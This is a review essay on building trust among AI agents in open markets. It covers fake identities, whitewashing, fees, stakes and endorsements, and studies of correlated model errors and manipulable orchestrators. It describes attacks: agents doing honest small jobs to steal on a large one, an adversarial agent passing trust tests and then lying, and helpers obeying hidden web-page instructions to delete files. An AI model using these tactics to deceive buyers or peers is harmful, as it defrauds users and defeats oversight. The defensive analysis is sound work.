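Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence expensive. A reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute showed the review to be false, or a review could count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. The price is hard to set. If each review cost a nonrefundable dollar, Agent 12's 11 false reviews would cost $11, and a single $20 sale would more than cover it. The charge would have to grow with the sales that a score attracts. But honest reviewers would pay it too, and few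 people would spend a dollar to review a one-cent service.

Counting payments instead of charging for reviews avoids this burden, but the owner of the 12 agents could have them pay one another. Limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder would make that harder, but thousands of honest customers of one exchange would then share the influence of a single reviewer.

Starting from trusted agents works better because the owner can't create that trust alone. Anduin uses this to make manipulation expensive, and AgentValve uses it to limit how much honest buyers can have at risk at any one time. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) call this kind of aim "Sybil tolerance" in *MeritRank*. A Sybil-tolerant network allows for false identities and aims to limit what they can gain. This is a weaker guarantee than a trustworthy score for every agent, but it can hold while anyone remains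 free to register.

Such a system still needs some agents to start from, and it provides no information about an agent that none of them has reached. Agent 14, the excellent newcomer, would score zero, the same as 7′, 8′ and 9′.

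## How a network and its newcomers get their first trust

Agent 14 forecasts well, but it has no reviews, no past customers and no place in anyone's trust graph. Buyers won't hire it without a record, which it can only get by being hired. Each buyer would also prefer another buyer to go first, because the first customer takes all the risk while everyone who reads the review benefits.

A newcomer to a working market has neighbours with records, who can recommend it, lend it some of their standing or pass on work they are too busy to do. On the day a network starts, nobody can do this, because all 20 agents are in Agent 14's position. The first trust then has to come from outside, for example from money, contracts between firms or a list of names that someone chose. A method that admits newcomers well may therefore be useless for starting a network.

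### The price of free names

If Agent 9 can sell a worthless forecast and return as Agent 21, a sensible buyer has to be suspicious of every unknown name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much suspicion is needed and the losses it causes.

In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but a player can take a new name for free.

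If names were permanent, players could cheat anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and that threat would keep everyone honest. When new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player, or one honest player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

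What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, and the established player cheats it a fraction q of the time. Now suppose an established player considers cheating another one. It would gain 1 immediately. If it was still playing in the next round, it would be a newcomer, and whenever dues applied it would be worse off. It would lose 2 if it met an established player, who would cheat it, and 1 if it met another newcomer, from whom it could no longer collect dues. The expected loss is

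q(1 − α)[2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α).

Cheating stops paying when this loss reaches 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be at least 1 / (0.9 × 1.9) ≈ 0.58, so established players cheat newcomers in 58 per cent of their meetings. The average gain per round falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α) ≈ 0.95.

If a quarter of the players leave each round, the average gain falls to 0.86. Freely available new names would therefore reduce the average gain more in a market where owners often replace their agents and start again with new keys.

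Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than letting established players take something from newcomers. An established name always has to be worth enough more than a new one that players don't benefit from cheating and starting again. Taking from newcomers creates that difference with the least loss to the group, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose. Giving newcomers only trivial jobs until they have proved themselves leaves the group worse off, because nobody gains what the newcomers give up.

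By this reasoning, Agent 14 should offer its first customers a discount. New sellers on eBay were already accepting lower prices when the paper appeared. In an online market for playing cards, newcomers had to send their card first and hope the established trader would send one back.

The model assumes that players know at once when someone has cheated them and that the public record is accurate. Neither assumption holds for forecasts sold through a registry full of false reviews, so the dues there would probably have to be higher.

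### Eighteen good jobs

Every meeting in the model has the same stakes, but real jobs differ in size, and a newcomer can use small ones to prepare for a large theft. A common formula, the beta reputation rule, shows how. After s successes and f failures, it estimates the chance that an agent's next job will go well as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

This is the same as assuming that every agent has already had one success and one failure. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and 18 successes without a failure bring it to 19/20, or 0.95.

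If newcomers start with an estimate of 0.5, any agent with more failures than successes does better under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing. Starting each newcomer with one assumed success and four assumed failures would lower the initial estimate to 0.2 and make whitewashing less attractive, but an honest newcomer would then need 75 successes to reach 0.95.

Suppose Agent 21 cleans 18 small datasets well, for $1 each. A buyer then offers it a $1,000 job. With an estimated 0.95 chance of success, the buyer expects to lose only $50 on average, so it pays in advance, and Agent 21 disappears with the money. The formula assumes that jobs are independent and equally likely to succeed, but Agent 21 deliberately did the small jobs well and failed the large one.

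One remedy is to weight each past success by its value relative to the job on offer. Eighteen $1 jobs then count as 0.018 of a success for a $1,000 job, so the estimate is only 1.018 / 2.018 ≈ 0.504. Agent 21 would need $18,000 of honest work to reach 0.95.

Another remedy is to cap what buyers can have at risk with an agent. Suppose the cap is $1 plus the value of the agent's successful sales so far. AgentValve uses a similar rule, since a satisfied buyer's trust in a seller grows only by the amount it paid. The cap changes what Agent 21 can take:

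| | Honest jobs first | Their total value | Most it can then take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 0.95, no cap | 18 | $18 | $1,000 |
| Cap, with $1 jobs | 18 | $18 | $19 |
| Cap, with each job as large as the cap allows | 10 | $1,023 | $1,024 |

In the last row, the jobs double in size from $1 to $512. Agent 21 needs fewer jobs than before, but has to do about as much honest business as it later steals. The theft still pays if the agent plans to leave anyway. If it makes a 20 per cent profit on honest work and could sell $1,024 worth every month, six months of honest work would earn it more than stealing once.

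The cap doesn't explain the first dollar, which somebody has to risk before there is any record. If a network gave every new name a $1 allowance, an owner with 10,000 names could take $10,000. The allowance therefore has to depend on something harder to multiply than names.

### Buying the first dollar of trust

AgentValve sells first trust. Its TrustRoots are the counterpart to EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. When the contract starts, AgentValve gives them a fixed amount of trust to extend to others. A TrustRoot can also set aside a budget for newcomers.

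Suppose Agent 14 pays a $5 fee. The contract adds $5 to the arrow from a root to Agent 14 if the root's budget allows it. Nobody reviews the application, and Agent 14 never gets the fee back. A new buyer can then make its first purchase through the same root, even though the root has no reason to trust that buyer. If the buyer pays Agent 14 $5 and is satisfied, it gets its own $5 arrow to Agent 14. Anyone who trusts the buyer can now reach Agent 14, and the root's $5 is free to support another first purchase. At the prices Zhang and colleagues assumed, registering and joining would cost another 6 to 28 cents in network fees.

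An attacker gains nothing under this arrangement just by creating false names. A hundred names with $5 of trust each cost $500 in entry fees, the same as one name with $500 of trust. But the fee only matches what the attacker can take at one time. If the deadline for complaints passes before buyers can tell that a forecast was bad, the attacker can use the same $5 of trust to sell one worthless forecast after another. The attacker could also buy up a root's whole budget, and honest newcomers would have to wait until the root renewed it.

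Another weakness of fees, as Friedman and Resnick point out, is that a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. In their example, one group cares only a hundredth as much about each dollar as the other. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to a poor player, and so 0.01 to a rich one, and a tenth of the players leave each round. To outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, a new name has to cost about $111, since 0.9 × 0.01 × $111 ≈ 1. A poor player gains only about 10 in its whole time in the game, so it won't pay the fee. AgentValve reduces this problem by letting newcomers choose how much trust to buy. Most agents' payments today are around a cent, so even a dollar of trust would support many small sales.

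A stake costs honest newcomers less than an entry fee of the same size because they get it back. At 5 per cent interest, locking up $2,000 for a year costs Agent 14 $100, the same as a $100 entry fee, but it stands to lose 20 times as much if it cheats. The stake has to cover the combined payments of all its customers. If Agent 14 deposited $100 and 50 buyers each paid it $20 in advance, it could cheat them all, lose the deposit and still gain $900.

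Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees because a stake of this kind needs a central authority to judge complaints. Software can check exact conditions, such as "the file arrived by Friday", but not whether a wrong forecast was dishonest or just unlucky. If buyers vote on that instead, someone who controls many fake buyer accounts could take an honest seller's stake.

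### Working for it

A newcomer with no money can offer work. In *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026), the newcomers are computers whose owners want to share spare processing power. A computer earns credits by doing tasks for others and spends them on tasks of its own. Each newcomer receives starting credits but can't spend them until it has completed one task and the customer has signed for it.

To get that task, it doesn't have to beat established computers on trust. The software that assigns tasks gives each candidate a score for four things: whether it has the right skill, how idle it is, how quickly it responds and how far others trust it. Suppose the four have equal weight, and an established computer with a trust score of 0.8 responds as quickly as a newcomer with a score of 0. Leaving out the speed, which is the same for both, their scores are

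newcomer, completely idle: 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5

established computer, half busy: 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.575

established computer, 90 per cent busy: 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.475.

The newcomer gets the task once the established computer is more than 80 per cent busy. This lets newcomers start earning trust without relying on customers' kindness, because customers who refuse the risk would have to wait. It works only if there is more work than the established members can handle, which is never true on a network's first day.

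The customer's signature is a weak safeguard against false names. Jose argues that someone with many false names would have to do a real task under each one to release its credits, but the design also gives each new customer one free task. An owner with two names could order a trivial task under one, complete it under the other, and sign for the work. The main obstacles to this are a small computing puzzle at registration and limits on how many free tasks each key and each block of internet addresses can get.

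Like the beta rule, the trust score is flawed because it ignores how much a task is worth. Each successful task raises the score by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1. If that fraction is a tenth, 18 trivial tasks raise a newcomer's score from 0 to 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85. Jose assumes that members are selfish but not malicious, and presents a design but no experiments.

### Finding someone to vouch

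An established agent might know how good Agent 14 is even though the retailer doesn't. But a recommendation that costs nothing is worth little, so Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose to hold the endorser responsible. In their system, RepuLink, agents can endorse one another as well as give feedback on their dealings. A newcomer's starting score is

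(1 − w) × the sum of (endorser's reputation × newcomer's share of that endorser's endorsements),

where w is the weight that the system gives to dealings. The shares make endorsements scarce, because an agent that endorses ten others equally gives each of them a tenth of its support.

Suppose w is 0.5. A warehouse's agent with a reputation of 0.10 endorses Agent 14 and four others equally, and a haulier's agent with a reputation of 0.04 endorses Agent 14 and one other. Agent 14 starts with

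0.5 × (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.5) = 0.02,

before the system rescales all scores to add up to 1.

If Agent 14 then gets bad feedback, its endorsers lose reputation. The system turns the total amount of negative feedback into a severity between 0 and 1. A direct endorser's penalty is the severity times the newcomer's share of its endorsements times a discount, γ. Any agent that endorsed the endorser loses a fraction of that penalty, which is multiplied by γ again and by the endorser's share of that agent's endorsements. If the severity is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the warehouse's agent loses 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08, which is most of its reputation. An agent that gave half its endorsements to the warehouse's agent loses 0.02. The system rewards endorsers of agents that do well in the same way.

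A small simulation shows the effect on three agents that each did well in 60 per cent of their dealings. One had endorsed a good agent, one a bad agent and one nobody. All three started at 0.8 on the chart's scale. After 30 rounds, the agent that had endorsed a good one had risen to about 0.87, and the agent that had endorsed a bad one had fallen to about 0.60.

Wu and Konstantinidis tested the starting scores on data from Epinions, a consumer review site whose members listed the people they trusted. The network had 75,879 members and 508,837 links. They added three newcomers with 50 endorsers each, choosing mainly members with high reputations for the first, average reputations for the second and low reputations for the third. The newcomers' scores were high, average and low respectively. The formula guarantees this result, so the test only confirms that the program follows the formula.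 To show that endorsements predict good behaviour, they would have had to follow real newcomers and see which ones cheated.

Another of their tests suggests that endorsements are less informative to a buyer than dealings. They ranked members of two bitcoin markets and measured how often the system placed a member with a good reputation above one with a bad one. In the larger market, the rate rose from 74 to 81 per cent as they increased the weight on dealings from 0.1 to 0.9. The evidence is limited because the endorsements came from Epinions, not from the markets themselves. Still, it makes sense to rely on endorsements at first and give them less weight as a newcomer builds its own record.

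Liability also exposes endorsers to attacks by false identities. The published formula adds up negative feedback from everyone, regardless of reputation, so the owner of 12 false agents could use them to file complaints against Agent 14 and harm the warehouse and the haulier too. Both might then stop endorsing newcomers. Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attacks for future work.

Endorsement can't start a network either, because nobody has a reputation to risk yet. Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, suggest bringing reputations in from outside. They describe a plan from NANDA, a project at MIT with several partner companies, to begin with closed groups of firms that already know one another, such as banks or logistics partners. The firms' existing relationships would supply the first trust. As their agents built up records, the firms could reveal selected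 parts of them to the public network.

This is probably the easiest way to begin, because a bank that cheats another bank can be sued as well as rated badly. But the records are less useful outside the group, since an agent that behaved well under a contract may behave differently towards a stranger who can't sue. And if firms can choose which parts of a record to reveal, they will prefer the good parts. Balija and colleagues have not tested the plan, and it doesn't help Agent 14 unless one of the firms already knows its owner.

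### One start for each person

Dues exist because a cheat can come back under another name. They would be unnecessary if people couldn't replace their identities. Friedman and Resnick designed such an identity, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and gives them at most one identifier for each market. A blind signature still lets the person stay anonymous.

They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper. The person writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the person's signature, makes sure they haven't applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The person can now prove that the new name is genuine, but the intermediary has never seen it. In practice, the name is a public key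 and arithmetic replaces the envelope.

Such an identifier would be optional, but a player who refused one would seem to be planning to cheat, so all honest players would want one. In the model, newcomers could then expect the same treatment as everyone else, and almost complete cooperation would return.

World, a cryptocurrency project that Sam Altman co-founded, offers a similar idea for agents. ForkLog reported that World launched a test version of its AgentKit software in March 2026. World already issues an identity called World ID to people who have their irises scanned. According to World's press release, which The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* summarises, a person can pass this identity on to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human is behind it without revealing who. The agent can present this proof when it makes an x402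 payment.

These are the maker's claims about a product in testing, but the problem is real. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* quotes World's own example, Moltbook, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote cryptocurrencies. A $1 starting allowance for each of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have put $1.5 million at risk, while $1 per owner would have put about $17,000 at risk.

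Counting people doesn't measure skill, so the retailer still wouldn't know whether Agent 14 can forecast. Counting people would stop whitewashing only if the same person's agents always showed the same mark within a market. If each new agent proved only that some unique person owned it, Agent 9's owner could cheat and start again with a new agent.

People can also lend or sell their proofs. If a market gave every verified person $50 of trust, an attacker could profit from any proof it could rent for less than $50. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identity, but people may be less careful with a proof they use for nothing else.

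### Several anchors or one

All these methods leave somebody in control of the first trust:

| Source of first trust | What it makes scarce | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen roots | The roots' trust | Whoever picks the roots | A root turns dishonest or favours its friends |
| Entry fee | Money that newcomers never get back | Whoever sets the fee and the budget | Rich attackers pay and poor newcomers can't |
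| Stake | Money that newcomers can lose | Whoever judges complaints | The judge is wrong, or the theft exceeds the stake |
| Endorsement | Established members' reputations | Those members | Newcomers without contacts find no endorser |
| Early contribution | Completed work | Customers who sign for it | One owner acts as both worker and customer |
| Group of known firms | Business relationships | The member firms | Outsiders stay outside |
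| Proof of a unique human | People | The issuer of the proof | People rent out their proofs |

Each of these methods arguably brings back the central authority that designers wanted to remove. That includes endorsement, even though any member can endorse. When RepuLink starts, every member's endorsements carry equal weight, so an owner who registered 12 of the first 20 names would have 60 per cent of the influence. Somebody therefore has to decide who the founding members are. SwarmHarness needs research institutions or similar "anchor operators" to provide spare capacity at the start, because customers won't come to an empty network and computer owners won't join one without customers. Douceur showed that a large open network can't reliably tell false identities from real ones without an authority, which suggests that no design will avoid the problem completely.

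The usual reply is that having several anchors, any of which members can replace, is very different from having one they can't replace. The strength of this reply depends on what the anchors do.

Some anchors only help newcomers find the network. A computer that joins SwarmHarness needs the address of at least one member, which it can get from a "seed" server. Jose plans to begin with one seed server run by the project, then add others run by independent operators, and finally make them all optional. Once a computer has joined, it finds other members by itself and the seed has no further power over it. A dishonest seed could give a newcomer only the addresses of an attacker's machines, but a newcomer that asks five seeds needs just one honest answer to find the real network.

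Anchors that vouch for newcomers are harder to add safely. As with certificate authorities, each extra root that can admit a seller on its own adds to the risk. Requiring several roots to agree reduces that risk. If three of five roots have to agree, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that enough are dishonest to admit a false seller is about one in 100,000. But Agent 14 would then have to persuade three roots instead of one. AgentValve instead requires only one root, but limits how much trust that root can give newcomers automatically by setting it a budget.

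A root can also become less important over time. Suppose Agent 14 starts with $5 of trust from a root and then makes 20 successful $5 sales to different buyers. It then has another $100 of trust from those buyers, so it would lose less than 5 per cent of its total if the root disappeared. Other buyers could still reach it if they had some path to those 20 buyers. An agent on a platform such as SAGA never becomes this independent, because it has to keep getting new keys from the Provider.

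Proof of a unique human is the hardest kind of proof to spread over several anchors. Friedman and Resnick note that competing issuers can't guarantee one identifier per person unless they share their lists. Without sharing, five careful issuers would let each person have up to five identities, which is far better than no limit. One careless issuer would remove the limit in every market that accepted its proofs. Replacing World would also mean checking all its users again, unless World handed over its records.

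Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed to keep a single issuer but make it replaceable. Companies would bid for the right to issue identifiers in a market. The winner would have to charge a fixed fee, meet a deadline for each application and submit to regular audits, or lose the right to a competitor. The issuer would still be a single point of failure while its contract lasts, and someone would have to run the auction and read the audits.

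## Do AI agents judge independently and use trust well?

Once a network has admitted its members, it depends on their judgement. Voting helps only if the voters don't all make the same mistakes, and reviews and trust scores help only if agents act sensibly on them. Tests of language models cast doubt on both assumptions.

### A flaw shared by seven voters

Take the group of seven again, which can tolerate two faults. If each agent fails separately 1 per cent of the time, three or more fail together about 3.4 times in 100,000. Now add a 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all seven wrong at once, perhaps because they run on the same model. The group's chance of failure becomes

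0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000034 ≈ 0.00503.

The shared flaw causes more than 99 per cent of these failures. A single agent would now fail about 1.5 per cent of the time, so seven agents are only three times as reliable as one, not 300 times. Expanding the group to 100 would remove almost all the risk from separate failures but would not reduce the 0.5 per cent risk from the shared flaw.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance of getting a question that each member is more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on these questions, though more reliable on others.

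A common formula estimates how many independent votes a group of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Even at r = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. On the other, which covered 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also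 shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may vote less independently.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which raises agreement between models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, on ten benchmarks. They found more shared errors than chance would produce, even after allowing for this effect.

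The overlap may be even greater for forecasts, which are what the retailer wants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula their three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Twenty agents built on these models would be worth at most about 1.3. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research on other questions. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

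When models make the same errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one of three datasets and lost to it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other two.

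Votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, estimated that 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on agreement between different models. But when its four models agreed on a wrong answer, they had usually made the same mistake in reasoning. All four set up one physics problem in the same wrong way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, so a buyer comparing their answers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

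### One agent that won't give way

Agents that start with different views can lose their independence by talking to one another. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a group and told one to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. They used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. They counted how many honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the group got right without an attacker.

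The attacker changed 65 per cent of these answers when it was the hub that all messages passed through, 33 per cent when every agent heard from every other agent, and 24 per cent when it was a worker under an honest hub.

A formula from sociology closely matched how the agents' views changed. Once the views have settled,

final view = (1 − ψ) × initial view + ψ × average final view of the agents it hears.

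Here ψ measures how readily an agent gives way to others, and the attacker's ψ is 0. Suppose the five honest agents have ψ = 0.5 and give equal weight to everyone they hear. If the attacker is the hub, the workers hear nobody else, so they all end up halfway between their own view and the attacker's. The attacker's view then makes up

(1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 ≈ 58%

of the group's average. Its share is 31 per cent if everyone hears everyone, and 23 per cent if the attacker is a worker. If ψ were 1, the honest agents would eventually adopt the attacker's view completely in all three cases.

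A lower ψ protects the group but makes it harder to reach any agreement. Language models already have trouble agreeing, and an attacker can exploit this without persuading any of them. When Berdoz and colleagues added a single hostile agent to their groups of Qwen3 agents, the groups rarely reached any agreement, mostly because they ran out of time.

Abedini and colleagues also tried to teach the agents whom to trust. The system's owner gave each agent ten test questions with known answers and turned its accuracy into a trust weight. Each message then carried its sender's weight, and the agents had instructions to follow the weights rather than a simple majority. The table gives the share of right answers that the attacker changed, averaged over the three arrangements:

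| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust weights | 19% | 9% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
| Fixed weights, attacker fails the test | 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| Fixed weights, attacker passes the test | 83% | 95% | 61% | 46% | 78% |
| Updated weights, attacker passes the test | 35% | 15% | 8% | 17% | 36% |

The trust weights worked well until the attacker answered the test questions honestly and started lying afterwards. It then did far more damage than it could have without them. Agent 21 used the same trick with its 18 small honest jobs. Updating the weights using a random fifth of later questions repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models still performed worse than with no weights.

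This defence also needs a central owner who already knows the right answers to some of the questions.

### A familiar name against the evidence

An orchestrator has to decide which of its agents to believe. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators rely on the evidence or on the agents' names. The orchestrators were two versions each of GPT-5.6, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax. Each had four agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page.

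In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool contained a script that would delete every cache folder. The orchestrator gave the job to a helper falsely labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family. That helper ran the script, and another helper checked it only after the files had been deleted.

The orchestrators still acted on the risky answer in 72 per cent of cases on average when another helper had contradicted it. In OpenCode, one of three software frameworks in the study, the rate was 49 per cent for the larger GPT-5.6 model and 100 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This failure occurred in only 760 of 27,826 runs, partly because in many runs no helper contradicted anything.

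Orchestrators obtained the risky answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky answer determined their final action rose less, from 18.1 to 25.3 per cent. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the mix of models changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

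Impressive titles can also sway models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models hints that credited wrong answers to an expert, on questions they could otherwise answer. Gemma followed the expert 66 per cent of the time, and Claude and Qwen 37 per cent. When the same wrong answers were credited to an AI, Claude followed them only 1.3 per cent of the time. The wording of the hints also varied, which may account for some of the gap.

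Proof that a name is genuine doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Mao and colleagues tried three defences with MiniMax-M3 and scored the harm left at the end of each task, where a higher score is worse:

| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the names | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the names genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

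Harm rose in all three frameworks when the orchestrator had proof of the helpers' identities. Mao and colleagues recommend hiding the names. Doing so improved 20 of their 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. Identity systems such as SAGA and the Agent Name Service remain useful for finding out who is responsible, but an orchestrator doesn't need to see identities when it is choosing between answers.

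### More trust and more leaks

Trusting the right agent too much can also cause harm. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied pairs of agents in which one held sensitive information and the other needed help with a task. For example, a project manager's agent might ask for a team's total staff costs and receive everyone's name, salary and home address. Xu and colleagues ran 1,488 such conversations at three levels of trust and counted how often the first agent revealed more than the task required:

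| Trust level | GPT | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 42% | 37% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 50% | 56% | 71% |

They also report that agents completed more tasks at higher trust, and call the combination the "trust-vulnerability paradox". The trade-off is plausible, since an agent that refuses every request is safe but useless. But the evidence that higher trust helps agents complete tasks is weak. The success rates they report for Llama-3-8B are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, identical to its leak rates, so they may not have measured success separately.

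The experiment's design also caused part of the rise in leaks, because a higher trust level loosened the agent's rules about refusing requests and encouraged more detailed answers. The study still shows how much information such a setting can release even when nobody is trying to steal it.

Splitting the sensitive information between several agents cut Llama-3-8B's leak rate at high trust from 71 to 38 per cent, and adding a guardian agent to check replies cut it to 36 per cent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 50 to about 40 per cent with either defence.

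### The saboteur that everyone had spotted

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents can use trust they have built up themselves. Five agents negotiated over a project's budget, location and other terms, and one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same five met for 20 negotiations and updated their trust in one another after each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and every negotiation had at least one deal that was good enough for all four honest agents, so they could have passed it without the saboteur.

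The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini already agreed about 95 per cent of the time without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments in the main setting. But having trust scores didn't reliably help them agree. In a second setting, where most of the honest agents were readier to compromise, Grok agents reached a deal 45.5 per cent of the time without scores and 35.5 per cent of the time with scores that a simple formula calculated from the agents' feedback. When Sarker and colleagues also advised the agents on using those scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to 66 per cent.

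The agents' private reasoning suggests why they needed the advice. Some honest agents expected the saboteur to reject a good deal, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted against it too, which made it fail. The advice helped Grok more than Gemini. It didn't work when the scores were random or the same for everyone, so the agents needed informative scores as well as the advice.

The study also gives some evidence that agents report good behaviour more readily than bad. They reported far less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by the honest agents. Under the feedback formula, trust in the honest agents rose from 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. When Grok agents chose their own criteria and had no advice, their trust in the saboteur rose to 0.62.

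This may not be pure leniency, because the saboteur was trying to look reasonable and may have given them little to report. But a bias towards praise would matter for any network that collects reviews. If agents reported every success but only half of all failures, a seller that did 60 per cent of its jobs well would appear to succeed in

60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

of them. Buyers could still rank sellers correctly if every reviewer had the same bias, but a rule such as "hire anyone above 0.7" would let this seller through.

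### Mixed models, outside code and checks on results

Designers can try to correct these weaknesses by mixing models, calculating trust in ordinary code and checking results. Researchers have tested mixing models the most, with encouraging but uneven results.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated when they picked the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. Two judges are worth 1.4 independent votes at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.9 at 0.07. But the most independent panel did not always give the most accurate vote, presumably because its weaker members made more mistakes.

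Mixing model families also made corrections more effective. When a helper from the same family as the risky helper objected, Mao and colleagues' orchestrators still preferred the risky answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent when the objection came from another family.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a mix of models without knowing how the models work. They compress two models' answers together, and the more patterns the answers share, the smaller the result. The fifth of pairs with the least similar answers shared about half as many errors, beyond those expected by chance, as the fifth with the most similar answers. The link between similar answers and shared errors is modest, and they tested it only on pairs of models, not on groups of agents with tools and memories.

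*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can still fail together if they use the same bad data. If three forecasters run on GPT, Claude and Qwen but all buy data from the same faulty weather service, the retailer could get the same mistake three times. The retailer would need to know which data sources each forecaster uses, as well as which model.

The evidence for calculating trust in ordinary code is more limited. In the negotiation study, agents using the feedback formula identified the saboteur at least 89 per cent of the time in the main setting, with both models tested. Their deals were about as good as those of agents that worked out trust for themselves. But the models still supply the feedback, and the formula can't correct it if it is biased. Nipu and colleagues present their trust-gated permissions as a solution to the trust-vulnerability paradox,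 but have tested them only in a simulation without language models.

Code can also set the number of votes needed for a decision. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a method that accounts for shared errors and the cost of each kind of mistake. A group could require more votes to approve a $10,000 payment than to reject it. The method predicted losses on new cases for 28 models across four tasks, but the test used fixed panels, not an open market where members can lie or change their models.

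Checking results works best when someone knows the right answer and checks before any damage is done. In Mao and colleagues' tests with all four helpers, the risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of cases when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it corrected itself afterwards. But forcing a check before every action barely changed the final harm for MiniMax-M3, and in OpenClaw it made six of the eight measures worse. The orchestrator saw a safer answer in only a fifth of OpenClaw tasks, so it often had nothing to check against.

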